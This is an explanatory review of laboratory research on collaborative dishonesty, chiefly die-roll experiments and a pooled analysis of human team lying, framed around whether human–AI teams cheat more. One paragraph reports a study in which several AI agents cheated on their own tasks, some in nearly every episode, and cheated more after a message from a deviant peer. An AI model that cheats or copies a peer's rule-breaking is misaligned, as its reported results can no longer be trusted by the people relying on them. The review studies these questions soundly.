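# Do human–AI teams cheat more than individuals, and why

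## What counts as cheating in a team, and how it is measured

Collaborative dishonesty is lying in a group whose members' outcomes depend on one another. For example, Volkswagen engineers worked together to manipulate emissions tests so that their cars would meet American standards. Laboratory experiments on collaborative dishonesty go back to about 2005, and most use small sums of money and very simple tasks. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), a pooled analysis of these experiments, cites several in which people lied more with a partner than alone. The partner can now also be an AI system, which may suggest a figure, help decide on it, write it up or file it. Here, a human–AI team means at least one person and one AI system that both contribute to a single outcome.

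Whether human–AI teams cheat more depends on what they are compared with. Comparing them with a person who has no help shows how having an AI affects honesty, while comparing them with human teams shows the effect of replacing a human partner with an AI. A third comparison, between human teams and people working alone, shows the effect of a human partner. The result of any one comparison doesn't settle the other two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people working alone lie in 30% of the cases where lying would benefit them, pairs of people in 50%, and a person paired with an AI in 40%. Human–AI teams would then cheat more than individuals but less than human teams.

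In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that people asked machines for more cheating than they committed themselves. They warned that people do not necessarily ask more of machines than of other people, and found no meaningful difference between the two in a die-roll task. It is also unsafe to assume that results from experiments on humans alone apply when a machine is involved. One reason, given in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), is that people may believe a machine is better than a person at spotting a false statement, and behave accordingly.

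Some studies compare human–AI teams directly with human teams, but often on questions related to cheating rather than on cheating itself. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined approving loans with either a colleague or an AI system, then rated how responsible they were for a bad outcome. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to the ideal design. People did a task alone, then in a group of three with no, one or two AI members, then alone again. The study did not examine cheating, but it shows that one experiment can include individuals, human teams and human–AI teams.

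### The die-roll task

To compare rates of lying, researchers need a task in which people can earn money by lying, nobody gets caught, and the honest result is known in advance. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced a task that hundreds of later studies have used in some form. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and typed in the number. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. Only the first roll counted, and every screen repeated this rule. The experimenters stayed out of the room. They also told participants to roll several times, ostensibly to check that the die was fair, but actually so that the face left showing at the end would not reveal the first roll.

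A single report can't show that someone lied, because a person who reports a 5 may have rolled a 5. But honest people should report each number one time in six, for an average of 2.5 francs. If a large group's average is well above that, some of its members lied. Among 389 first-time participants, the average was about 3.5 francs.

The distribution of reports allows a rough estimate of how many people were honest and how many lied for the maximum payoff. Only 6.4% reported a 6, which paid nothing. Presumably nobody lies to earn nothing, so these people were honest. An honest person rolls a 6 one time in six, so honest people made up about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%, of the group. The full five francs were claimed by 35%, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. The extra 18 percentage points are people who rolled something else. They should be five sixths of everyone willing to lie for the maximum,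 since the other sixth would have rolled the winning number anyway, so multiplying by 6/5 gives 22%. Both estimates are upper limits. Reports of 4 were also more common than chance would predict (27%), so some people lied but claimed less than the maximum. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi call them partial liars.

To test whether the low reports reflected only embarrassment about looking greedy, and not honesty, the experimenters took the die away and let 34 people choose a payment. Of these, 85% took all five francs, compared with 35% who claimed that amount in the main experiment. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that most of the restraint in the main experiment had to do with telling the truth about the die.

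Many later studies show the roll on a computer screen instead. The researcher can then check every report against the true number, but the participant loses the privacy that made the original design work. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used this version in 2025 and acknowledge that it tends to make people more honest. About 95% of their participants told the truth in all ten rounds when reporting for themselves, though they were also playing for cents. We can therefore learn very little about Americans and Swiss students by comparing that 95% with the 39% from Zurich. The same caution applies to any comparison of raw lying rates between studies, so the differences that matter are those between conditions within a study.

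The die-roll task has some value in predicting real-world dishonesty. Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which it predicted fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices.

### Two people, two dice

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) adapted the task for pairs. Player A rolls a die in private and reports a number. Player B sees the report, rolls a separate die in private, and reports a number too. If the reports match, each player earns that number in euros, so two reports of 4 earn each player €4. If they differ, neither earns anything. The pair plays 20 rounds. This is the aligned-payoff version, in which both players always earn the same amount.

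The honest baseline takes two steps. Whatever number A reports, an honest B has one chance in six of rolling the same, so an honest pair should match in 1 round of 6, or 3.33 rounds out of 20. An honest A reports 3.5 on average. Expected earnings per person per round are therefore

3.5 × 1/6 = €0.58.

The most a player can earn in a round is €6, roughly ten times as much. (Leib and colleagues use the same €0.58 as the zero point of the scale on which they compare different tasks.)

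Player B can inflate this sum more than player A, because B decides whether the reports match, while A can only raise the value of a match. If A reports a 6 every time and B stays honest, the chance of a match is still one in six, and each player's expected payout is 6 × 1/6 = €1. If A is honest and B matches every time, each player's expected payout is €3.50. A high payout can come from one dishonest player or two, and telling which requires both players' reports.

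In the team task, player B's cheating shows up in how often B's reports match A's. The spread of B's reports can look normal even when B is lying. Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* that a player B who copies an honest A in every round will report an ordinary spread of 1s to 6s, which would look innocent in the one-person task.

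Repeated rounds allow researchers to detect lying by individuals. One match proves nothing, but the chance of honestly matching 20 times in a row is (1/6)^20, or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. A player who reports 20 straight matches is virtually certain to have lied, although researchers can't tell in which rounds. Weisel and Shalvi call such players brazen, and also use the term for a player A who reports only 6s.

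The match rate of pairs cannot be compared with individuals' reports in the Zurich experiment, because the opportunities and rewards differ. To test whether teamwork had caused the pairs' frequent lying, Weisel and Shalvi had 36 other people play both parts alone, rolling twice and reporting twice for the same stakes. These individuals reported matches in 55% of rounds, compared with 81.5% for pairs.

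### What makes dishonesty collaborative

Leib and colleagues count a lie as team cheating when four conditions hold: the lie takes place in a group, more than one member can misreport the facts, the members' outcomes depend on one another, and at least one member gains from the group's dishonesty, though the others need not. A salesman who pads his own expenses does not meet these conditions, even if he shares an office with colleagues, because his claims don't depend on theirs.

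Groups can reach a dishonest result by different routes, and Leib and colleagues sort the experiments by how the group decides:

- In a joint decision the members talk and settle on one answer, as a committee does when it chooses who deserves the annual bonus.
- In a simultaneous decision each member reports separately and at the same time. Colleagues back from the same business trip file their own expense claims, and the company pays only if the claims look alike.
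- In a sequential decision one member acts and the next one responds, as when one employee writes a report and another has to approve it.

The dyadic die-roll task is sequential, like much office work with AI, where the AI writes a draft and a person approves it.

Two motives recur in explanations of behaviour in these settings. Honest-image concern is the wish to see oneself, and be seen by others, as honest. It reduces lying and may explain why some people in Zurich claimed four francs when they could have had five. Prosocial concern is the wish to benefit others, here mainly one's teammates. It can increase lying, because a false report that also pays a partner is easier to think of as a favour.

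The four conditions fit human–AI teams badly. Most AI systems earn nothing, so it is hard to say that their outcomes depend on anyone's report, and a system that only gives advice has no report to falsify. Under a strict reading, a person who cheats with a chatbot's help is often just an individual cheating with a tool. Leib and colleagues excluded experiments in which the partner was a pre-programmed simulation, so their pooled figures apply only to people working with other people. Even a study that uses a computer as the partner may not be about AI. Mokos and colleagues had software act as player A but told participants that a real person at another university was rolling the die, so they measured behaviour towards a supposed human.

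### Four roles for an AI

Another scheme is based on what the other party does. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) reviewed research on how people corrupt one another and asked whether AI could do the same in each of four roles.

As a *role model*, the AI behaves badly and people copy it; a trader might imitate a trading algorithm's manipulative strategy. As an *adviser*, it recommends the dishonest option and leaves the choice to the person. As a *partner*, it breaks a rule together with the person to reach an outcome that benefits both. As a *delegate*, it carries out the task for the person, called the principal, who keeps the gain and may never have spelled out how to obtain it.

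Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan predicted that AI partners and delegates would be more worrying than AI role models and advisers. Role models and advisers change what a person thinks is acceptable, and the evidence available in 2021 suggested that machines were no better at this than people, although they could reach far more people at once. Partners and delegates make people more comfortable acting against their values without changing those values. An AI in either role is opaque, offers anonymity, and distances the person from whoever bears the loss, so people can profit from cheating and still think well of themselves.

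The argument had some research behind it for delegates but very little for partners, and the three authors wrote that much of their section on partners was speculation. They did not know whether people would blame a machine accomplice, think of it as gaining anything, or fear that it might report them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper on how human preferences evolve when people choose AI agents to act for them, still cites the scheme and singles out the partner and the delegate.

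The scheme has no separate category for writing with an AI. The 2021 paper mentions students who had a language model produce their essays, but only as an example of technology making cheating easier. How co-writing is classified depends on who does what. A student who pastes in the question and submits the answer has used the AI as a delegate. If the student and the AI pass drafts back and forth, the AI is closer to a partner, though it has no stake in the mark. If it only comments on a finished draft, it is an adviser. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that these roles can overlap and blend into one another, and in co-writing the AI's role can shift several times in an afternoon.

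AI models also differ widely in how often they cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested whether AI agents cheat on tasks of their own, and found that 62.9% of those with a silent peer did. That average includes the two Claude models, which never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, which cheated in nearly every episode. DeepSeek's rate was 78.3% with a silent peer, 98.3% after a message from a deviant peer and 45.0% after a message from an honest one. Results from an experiment that pairs people with a single model may therefore not apply to teams that use other models.

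### Lies, errors and permitted help

In the die-roll task, a lie is a report that differs from the first roll. People also misremember their rolls, but these mistakes should lower a report about as often as they raise it, so they add noise to the average without shifting it much. This is an advantage of judging a group rather than a person.

Working with AI adds a new source of honest error. An analyst who passes on a sales figure that a chatbot made up has reported something false, and she may have been careless, but she has lied only if she knew or suspected it was false. Cases where people prefer not to know are harder to classify. In delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, some participants instructed a machine to report die rolls by turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The researchers counted anyone who chose the profit end as a full cheat, although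 that person never typed a false number. This is fair in that setting, because only a false report can raise the profit once the die has landed. It would be unfair to count a shopkeeper who gives a pricing program the same instruction as a cheat, because a shop can make money honestly.

The measurements described above concern the user, but who is responsible when a machine misreports is a separate question. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis attributes responsibility to the user who encourages the cheating, the developer who leaves out safeguards, and the design of the system people use to give instructions.

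Using an AI is not in itself cheating. A student who uses a chatbot in a course that allows it has broken no rule and deceived nobody. The die-roll task prints its rule on every screen, but many workplaces and classrooms have no clear rule about AI, or have one that many people there have not read. People may also keep quiet about help that was allowed. A survey of how many employees used AI, or hid that they did, therefore cannot show how many cheated unless we also know what their employers permitted.

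## Experiments comparing human teams with individuals

Only a few experiments have given human teams and people working alone the same task. Most found more lying in teams, some found no difference, and in one, teams told fewer outright lies than individuals. Much of the variation in results seems to depend on who gains from the lie, who loses, and whether the partners can trust each other.

### Pairs who need matching dice

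The usual starting point is Weisel and Shalvi's dyadic die-roll experiment with 316 students in Jena, Germany. Thirty-six students worked alone, and the rest worked in pairs, with 20 pairs under each of seven pay rules. Everyone received their earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 20.

Pairs with aligned payoffs reported matches in 81.5% of rounds and individuals in 55%, but some of those matches were genuine. If the dice agreed in one round in six, pairs faked a match in about 78% of the remaining rounds and individuals in about 46%. Player A also lied, reporting an average of 5.02, when honest reports would average 3.5.

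Half of these B players were brazen, compared with 19% of individuals and 15% of B players under the other six pay rules. Five of the 20 A players reported only sixes, and all five had a partner who matched every time. Five of the other 15 A players had such a partner. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that B players took a run of sixes as an invitation to lie. B players may also have influenced A players, since an A player whose partner matched every six had good reason to keep reporting sixes.

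### Changing who gains

In three of the other treatments, Weisel and Shalvi kept player A's pay as it was and changed what player B earned.

| Player B's pay | Matches reported in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| The number matched, same as player A | 16.3 |
| €6 for any match | 15.3 |
| €1 for any match | 12.2 |
| €1 every round, match or no match | 8.3 |
| *One person playing both parts* | 11.0 |
| *Honest baseline* | 3.3 |

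Offering B €6 for any match made no detectable difference, perhaps because the pairs were already lying so much. Paying B a fixed €1 halved the number of matches. These B players still reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would, even though only A profited from them. They reported fewer than people working alone, but Weisel and Shalvi give no statistical test of that difference. It therefore only suggests that a team may cheat less than an individual if the member best placed to lie gains nothing by it.

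The same changes to A's pay had almost the same effects, which is odd because A can't control whether the reports match. Perhaps B players cared how much A stood to gain. They may also have had a more selfish motive, since an A player who earns €1 for any match has no personal reason to report high numbers, and lower numbers from A make a match worth less to B.

A pair with aligned payoffs cost the experimenters €8.56 a round, €7.40 more than an honest pair would have cost (€1.16). With B on a fixed euro, the pair cost €2.80, which reduced the excess by 78% to €1.64. Part of that remaining excess was higher pay for B, since an honest B would have averaged only €0.58 under aligned payoffs. An honest pair would have cost €1.58 with B on the fixed euro, so lying added €1.22. Weisel and Shalvi also see the fixed euro as a way to screen job applicants, because an honest applicant should welcome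 a 72% rise, and turning it down suggests they expect to earn more by lying.

They repeated two of the treatments, aligned payoffs and the fixed payment for B, with 236 students in Nottingham. Lying rates were close to those in Jena, and doubling every payoff did not change them. In another version, everyone received an extra £2 per round whether or not the reports matched. Pairs with aligned payoffs lied somewhat less in this version, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.08), and 15% of B players were brazen, compared with 30% without the extra payment. Nobody in Nottingham worked alone, so the comparison between pairs and individuals still comes only from the 20 pairs and 36 people in Jena. A gap as wide as the one found there would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003), but with so few pairs its true size could be quite different.

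### What changes when the second person is removed

The people working alone faced the same dice, the same rules and the same price list as the pairs, in the same sessions. Several other things changed along with the number of people:

- A false pair of sixes paid €6 to someone working alone and €12 to a pair, so the pair's lie cost the experimenters twice as much.
- Someone working alone might have to tell two lies to claim that pair of sixes, and would know about both. In a pair each player tells at most one, and B never learns whether A's six was real.
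- Partners saw each other's reports and could adjust over 20 rounds. A person alone had no one to follow and no one watching.

The higher cost to the experimenters and the presence of a witness might have discouraged pairs from cheating, while splitting the lie between two people and being able to copy a partner probably encouraged it. The difference of 26 percentage points is the net effect of all four factors.

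In *Lying and team incentives* (2013), Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues had students in Bonn and Cologne roll a die once in private and report the number. They used the Zurich pay scale, which pays the reported number in euros for 1 to 5 and nothing for 6. One group of 156 kept what their own reports earned. Another 132 each had an anonymous partner, and the two split their combined earnings equally. Partners didn't talk or see each other's reports before making their own. Overstating a roll by one point cost the experimenters one euro under either rule, but under team pay the liar kept only half of it.

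Even so, team members lied more. Their reports averaged 3.86, compared with 3.31 under individual pay and 2.5 if everyone had been honest. Forty-five per cent of team members claimed the maximum, against 31% of those on individual pay. Because 288 people each made a single decision, this is stronger evidence than the Jena comparison, and it shows that a team effect can occur without any contact between members.

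Conrads and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which a person's report raised a partner's pay, but the partner's report had no effect on that person's earnings. The average fell to 3.36, almost the same as under individual pay. They concluded that benefiting a partner matters less than being able to obscure who lied. But they also mention a word-puzzle experiment by Wiltermuth in which people cheated more when someone else shared the gain. They ran the added arrangement in separate, later sessions, so comparisons with it are less reliable than the one between the two main groups.

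### Groups that talk before reporting

Members of most real teams can talk to each other. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2016), in *I Lie?*, showed 273 students in Munich a video of a die roll and asked them to type in the number. The computer had picked the video, so the researchers could identify every lie, and the students knew how the procedure worked. Each student reported three times. The first and third times, everyone reported alone. The second time, 39 students stayed alone while the others formed 78 groups of three. Group members watched the same roll, had up to five minutes to chat by text, and then entered their reports separately.

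In half of the groups, nobody earned anything unless all three members entered the same number. In the other half, each member's pay depended only on that member's own report. On the second occasion, 61.5% of the people working alone lied, compared with 89.7% among groups with shared pay and 86.3% among members of groups with separate pay. Shared pay therefore made no detectable difference once people could talk. This is somewhat relevant to AI partners because they can hold a conversation but usually earn nothing.

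Groups lied more than majority voting would predict. If most people are willing to lie, most groups will contain a majority of liars, and the honest member may go along. Kocher and colleagues estimated this effect by drawing imaginary groups of three from the people who had reported alone. On average, 26 of 39 imaginary groups had a majority of liars, compared with 35 of 39 real groups under each pay rule. Time to think doesn't explain the gap either. In an additional treatment, 39 people could spend five minutes writing down their thoughts before reporting alone, and 67% lied, which is not significantly more than the 61.5% among those who reported alone without this time.

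In 24 groups, all three members had told the truth on the first occasion, yet most of them lied after the chat. The rate was 92% when members shared their pay and 79% when they did not. Some of these members had seen a 5 the first time, so they had nothing to gain by lying then. Without them, the rates were 83% and 67%, from only 13 groups.

The gap also narrowed by the end. Among people who worked alone throughout, the rate of lying rose from 31% on the first occasion to 61.5% on the second and 72% on the third. Former group members, alone again on the third occasion, lied at rates of 82% and 85%, not significantly higher than 72%. Groups may partly have sped up a change that was happening anyway. Kocher and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because the group chat also changed what people believed about the honesty of others, and repetition alone had little effect on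 those beliefs.

### Joint reports, group size and a charity

In an earlier experiment, Muehlheusser, Roider and Wallmeier (2015) had pairs roll one die in private and agree on a single report, which set the pay of both members. Overall, the pairs lied about as much as individuals, according to *Honesty of Groups* (Muehlheusser, Promann and colleagues, 2024). Differences appeared only when the researchers separated the pairs by gender. Pairs of men lied more than pairs of women, and mixed pairs fell in between, closer to the pairs of men.

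The 2024 experiment by Muehlheusser and colleagues suggests that pairs may be too small to show the effect reliably. They formed 477 groups of two to five people. The members of each group saw the same die roll, discussed it by video, and earned nothing unless they agreed on a report. Groups of five lied more than twice as often as groups of two. All-male groups were the least honest. Groups with one woman lied substantially less, and additional women made no systematic difference.

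This could explain why groups of three in Munich lied more than individuals while the pairs in 2015 did not. This is only a guess, because nobody in the 2024 experiment did the group task alone. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who would cheat anyway. The researchers used a separate individual task to identify such people, and groups with more of them lied more. But even among pairs with no such members, pairs of men lied more often than pairs of women, so the members' own honesty did not fully explain how often pairs lied. However, the individual task came after the group task, and agreeing on a lie with others might have affected how people behaved in it.

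Muehlheusser and colleagues also describe two experiments that changed the conditions under which participants could lie. Dannenberg and Khachatryan (2020) compared groups of three with individuals and found that competition widened the gap between them. Castillo, Choo and Grimm (2022) used the Munich design but made a charity bear the cost of each lie, and found that groups of three and individuals behaved alike.

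The charity result is an important limit on how far the others generalize, because in nearly all of these experiments the money lost to cheating comes from a research budget. Someone in a group chat might argue that the university can afford the loss, but that argument is probably harder to make about a charity. Still, the Munich and charity experiments were separate studies, and finding no difference between groups and individuals does not prove that there was none. The result would be more convincing if one experiment had randomly assigned groups and individuals to both kinds of victim.

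### Deceiving an opponent

Teams behave differently in settings where a lie works only if someone believes it than in the die-roll task, where a lie always works. *Deception through telling the truth?!* (Sutter, 2007) used a game with a sender and a receiver. The sender knows that option A pays the receiver more and option B pays the sender more. The receiver doesn't know the payoffs and chooses an option after the sender says either that A pays the receiver more, which is true, or that B does, which is false. In the version with the most to gain, A paid the sender €5 and the receiver €15, and B reversed the amounts.

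Sutter ran three versions of the experiment with different payoffs, each with more than 90 pairs of individuals and 22 to 24 pairs of teams. The teams had two or three members. Individual senders sent the false message in 35% to 59% of cases, depending on the payoffs, while teams did so in 23% to 25%.

Teams look more honest on this count, but Sutter also asked senders what they expected the receiver to do. Individuals expected the receiver to follow their message 70% of the time, and teams only 44%. A sender who expects not to be believed can deceive by telling the truth. When Sutter counted every sender who expected the receiver to choose B, the rates were 61% to 89% for individuals and 68% to 88% for teams. The difference was not significant in any version. Sutter also filmed the teams' discussions. Of the 37 teams that sent the true message while expecting the receiver to choose B, 34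 said explicitly that the receiver would not believe them and that they would earn more as a result.

The trick probably failed more often than it worked, because receiving teams followed the message 59% of the time. Teams played against teams and individuals against individuals, so it is also unclear how much of the senders' suspicion came from being in a team rather than from facing one. Teams told fewer lies than individuals and intended about as much deception, so the experiment does not support the claim that groups are more dishonest, although Kocher and colleagues list it among the results suggesting this.

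Cohen, Gunia and colleagues (2009), in *Do Groups Lie More Than Individuals?*, similarly found that groups lied more than individuals when deception was guaranteed to earn the most money, and relatively less when honesty could be used strategically. They concluded that groups do whatever best serves their financial interest. On that view, groups lie more in the die-roll task because lying is profitable there, and they would look more honest than individuals in a task that rewarded honesty.

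### Partners who can cheat each other

In the matching task, a partner can spoil a lie but gains nothing by doing so, whereas an accomplice in a real fraud may run off with the money. In *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*, Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025) gave 378 students in Rome a version of the task in which participants could earn more by betraying their partner.

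In each round, a student could stay out and take 2 units of laboratory money, or enter and play with a partner. The first mover rolled a die and reported the result. The second mover saw the report, then rolled and reported too. If the reported numbers matched, each player earned that many units. If the second number was exactly one lower, the second mover earned the sum of both reports and the first mover got nothing. Otherwise, neither earned anything. A second mover who saw a 6 could therefore report a 6 and earn 6, or report a 5 and earn 11.

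Honest players should stay out because entering would earn them an average of 1.07 (0.58 from genuine matches and 0.49 from accidental undercutting), about half the reward for staying out. Purely selfish players should also stay out. A selfish second mover always undercuts, so the first mover's best report is a 1, which nobody can undercut, and each player earns 1. Entering makes sense only for someone who expects a partner willing to lie to the experimenters and loyal enough to share.

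The students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of six. Under public history, they saw the latest report of every group member who had played, each with an identifying symbol. Under private history, they saw only their current partner's previous report, with or without the symbol. All of them had earlier reported ten private die rolls by themselves, so Andrighetto and colleagues could compare the same people alone and in groups. They measured dishonesty by the share of sixes.

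| Role and information | Sixes when alone | Sixes in the game |
|---|---|---|
| First mover, public history | 33.5% | 52.1% |
| First mover, private with symbol | 19.4% | 24.5% |
| First mover, private without symbol | 22.3% | 24.2% |
| Second mover, public history | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| Second mover, private with symbol | 25.3% | 16.6% |
| Second mover, private without symbol | 21.7% | 12.8% |

Only first movers with public history reported significantly more sixes than they had alone, while second movers with private history reported significantly fewer. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that, except among first movers with public history, dishonesty in the game was similar to or lower than dishonesty alone.

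The share of sixes is a poor measure of lying by second movers, though. Answering a 6 with a false 5 lowers that share, even though the lie earns more than a false 6 would. After a first mover's 6, an honest second mover would report one of the two paying numbers, 5 or 6, a third of the time. The actual rate was 99% with public history, and 89% and 82% in the two private versions, so second movers lied a great deal in all three.

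Liars cooperated much less when history was private. With public history, 39% of the pairings ended in two sixes, compared with 12% and 9% in the private versions. Second movers undercut their partners in 31% of pairings with public history and in 37% to 39% without it. The threat of betrayal kept many pairs from taking the largest joint gain, which benefits the victim but is not the same as making people honest.

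Students chose to stay out in only 13.5% of decisions, although Andrighetto and colleagues estimate from the earlier rolls that about 54% of reports made alone were honest. They treat entering as a sign that a student meant to lie, but acknowledge that some may have hoped to report honestly and let a partner lie. The study has two other weaknesses. The individual rolls always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the change. And by chance, the students assigned to public history had taken part in more experiments and were already reporting more sixes on their own.

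### Conditions for a team effect

The evidence that teams lied more than individuals is clearest where a lie was sure to pay and the experimenters bore the cost. In that setting, either conversation or shared pay seems to be enough to produce the effect. The pairs in Jena, Bonn and Cologne shared their gains without talking, and half of the groups in Munich talked without sharing their gains.

Teams no longer lied more than individuals when the lie took money from a charity. They also did not intend to deceive more than individuals did when telling the truth could mislead an opponent just as well as lying. Pairs may have lied less than individuals when player B earned a fixed wage. When partners could steal from each other, whether teams cheated more than individuals depends on whether one counts false reports or successful frauds.

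The 2015 experiment by Muehlheusser, Roider and Wallmeier does not fit this pattern. Its pairs could talk, shared their pay and could tell a lie that was certain to work, yet they were no less honest than individuals. The difference may be due to group size, gender or chance. The evidence for the effect's limits is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because most of the limits rest on a single experiment. None of these experiments punished anyone for a false report, so they don't show whether teams would still lie more if a lie could get a member fired.

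## What the pooled data on human teams show

Most of the experiments above used one task under two or three sets of rules, so a difference between two of them could have many causes. Leib and colleagues pooled as many experiments on team lying as they could find, to see which conditions go with more lying. They screened almost 12,000 manuscripts and kept 34, about a third of them unpublished. These contained 123 treatments (versions of an experiment, such as each of the pay rules in Jena). The 10,923 participants made 87,771 decisions in 21 tasks, and nobody faced a penalty for lying.

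The evidence is narrower than the number of decisions suggests. The dyadic die-roll task supplied 78% of the decisions but only 47 of the 123 treatments, because pairs usually play it for about 20 rounds. About 70% of the participants were in Germany, the United States or the Netherlands.

### A common scale for lying

To compare tasks with different payoffs, Leib and colleagues converted each result into a standardised group report:

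score = (group's earnings − honest earnings) / (highest possible earnings − honest earnings)

In the dyadic die-roll task, honest earnings are the €0.58 baseline and the maximum is €6, so a pair that reports a double 4 scores

(4 − 0.58) / (6 − 0.58) = 0.63, or 63%.

On this scale, the pairs with aligned payoffs in Jena averaged about 68%.

When a group earns less than the honest amount, the denominator changes to honest earnings minus the lowest possible earnings. A pair whose reports don't match earns nothing and scores −100%. Because of this change, the order of averaging matters. Suppose one pair reports a double 6 and two pairs report no match. Their average earnings are €2 each, which gives a score of 26%. But if we score each pair first and then average 100%, −100% and −100%, we get −33%. (Leib and colleagues print 24% for the first figure, because they divided by the maximum without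 subtracting honest earnings.)

The overall average comes from the first method, and most comparisons between conditions come from the second, so figures from the two methods can't be compared with each other.

### The average, and how much it varies

Across the 123 treatments, the average score was 35.6%, meaning that teams took that share of the extra money they could have made by lying. A purely selfish team with no fear of punishment would have taken all of it.

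Treatment averages ranged from about zero to 96%. Leib and colleagues put I² at 96.7%, which means that sampling error explains very little of this variation. After removing that error, the standard deviation between treatments was about 26 percentage points, so the average in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from no lying to more than 80%. The choice of participants alone can make a large difference. In a 2021 experiment included in the pool, Gross and De Dreu first tested whether people tended to follow rules. Pairs of rule followers scored 15.7%, while pairs of rule breakers scored 40.7%.

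Joint decisions had the highest average, at 43.4%, followed by sequential decisions at 38.1% and simultaneous decisions at 25.4%. The simultaneous average is low largely because of Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016), in which groups of three reported how many number puzzles they had solved. The 17 treatments in that paper averaged 8.6%, while the other 20 simultaneous treatments averaged roughly 40%. When Leib and colleagues adjusted for other features of the experiments, only the gap between joint and sequential decisions came close to significance (21 points, p = 0.058).

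### Conditions that go with more or less lying

For most other comparisons, Leib and colleagues needed data on each separate group, which they had for 99 treatments. Fewer recorded gender and age.

| Condition | Difference in score, in percentage points | p |
|---|---|---|
| The lie harms a third party | −17.5 | 0.036 |
| Field rather than laboratory | −27.1 | 0.006 |
| Experimenters misled participants | −27.9 | 0.028 |
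| All women rather than all men | −8.1 | 0.003 |
| Each extra year of average age | −0.5 | 0.015 |
| Each extra dollar at stake (sequential tasks) | +1.3 | 0.007 |
| Three members rather than two | +1.2 | not significant |
| Members' payoffs not aligned | −9.9 | not significant |

These are mostly comparisons between different experiments, so each difference may reflect something else that the experiments didn't have in common.

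The result for third parties, for example, comes from simultaneous decisions, where harm to other participants or a charity was associated with scores almost 70 points lower. Joint decisions showed no significant effect, and the estimate for sequential decisions was 17.6 points more lying (p = 0.07). The simultaneous estimate is based on only 14 treatments. One of the experiments included is the charity version of the Munich design, *Are groups always more dishonest than individuals?* (Castillo, Choo and Grimm, 2022), which concluded that groups can even moderate dishonesty when it costs a charity money. A visible victim may not have the same effect when one person drafts a report and another approves it.

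The gap between laboratory and field matters more for the rest of the evidence, because nearly all of it comes from laboratories and online platforms. Before any adjustment, groups in the laboratory averaged 46.5%, groups online 37.5% and groups in the field 12.7%. Leib and colleagues suggest that people who sign up for paid experiments care more about money and less about looking honest. However, most of the field treatments were laboratory tasks run outside the laboratory. Researchers observed everyday behaviour in only two, where waiters gave pairs of restaurant diners too much change and the researchers recorded whether the diners returned it.

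Higher stakes went with more lying only in sequential tasks. A $10 difference in payoff would correspond to a 13-point difference in lying, yet doubling the payoffs in Nottingham had no effect. The pooled figure may not reflect the effect of money alone, because experiments with large payoffs may also have differed from the others in other ways.

The gender estimate assumes that each additional woman has the same effect. The later experiment by Muehlheusser and colleagues suggests that only the first woman matters. Half of the all-male groups lied, compared with 19% of groups with exactly one woman. The age estimate implies a 10-point gap between groups 20 years apart in age, but the gap could come from growing older, belonging to a different generation, or both.

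Leib and colleagues detected no effect of group size, but they could compare only pairs with groups of three. Muehlheusser and colleagues found that 16% of pairs lied, compared with 27% of groups of three, 36% of groups of four and 38% of groups of five. The gap between pairs and groups of three was not significant in their study either, so the two results are compatible.

The null result for payoff alignment is harder to reconcile with Jena, where paying player B a fixed euro halved the number of matches. Part of the explanation is that "not aligned" covers any rule under which members can earn different amounts. Averaging the fixed euro with rules like €6 for any match, which made no detectable difference in Jena, obscures the difference between them. The pooled estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 22 points less lying to 2 points more. It is compatible with the Jena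 result, but gives no reason to expect that every unequal pay rule makes a team more honest.

### Partners who lie together

Leib and colleagues looked for contagion in 32 treatments of the dyadic die-roll task, all with aligned payoffs. When the first mover was a brazen liar, reporting a 6 in every round, 67.7% of second movers were also brazen, matching every report, compared with 25.5% when the first mover was not brazen. Both partners were brazen in 12.1% of pairs, about twice the 5.9% expected if partners had behaved independently.

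This is good evidence that partners' lying is correlated. Where experimenters pair strangers at random, liars can't have sought each other out, and the statistical model allowed for differences between treatments. It is weaker evidence that one person's dishonesty makes another dishonest. A first mover who always reports a 6 also increases what the second mover can earn by lying, because every match is then worth €6. The second mover might lie more for the money, not because the partner's conduct makes lying seem acceptable. Totals for a whole game also don't show who influenced whom. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to control what the partner does, which is easiest with a simulated partner.

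Pairs whose first mover reported a 6 in the first round scored 51.8% over the game, and other pairs 20.2%. An early 6 may have encouraged the second mover to lie, but people willing to lie in the first round are also likely to lie in later rounds. In Scientific American's *The Dark Side of Collaboration*, Leib suggested zero tolerance for even small acts of deceit, to stop them spreading. The correlation makes that worth testing but doesn't show that stopping the first lie would prevent later ones.

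Lying also increased slowly as the game went on. First movers' reports rose by 0.009 per round, or less than a fifth of a point on the die over 20 rounds. For a second mover who began with a 50% chance of reporting a match, the estimated trend would raise that to about 56%. The increase remained after Leib and colleagues accounted for how much a match was worth. It need not come from having a partner, since people who worked alone in Munich also lied more with repetition.

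### What the pool says about teams and individuals

The main analysis compares groups with other groups, so the 35.6% does not measure how much teamwork adds to lying. In a supplementary comparison with people doing equivalent tasks alone, second movers lied more than individuals, while first movers did not differ from them. This fits the second mover's greater power to raise the pair's earnings. But the individuals and the pairs came largely from different studies, so this evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide.

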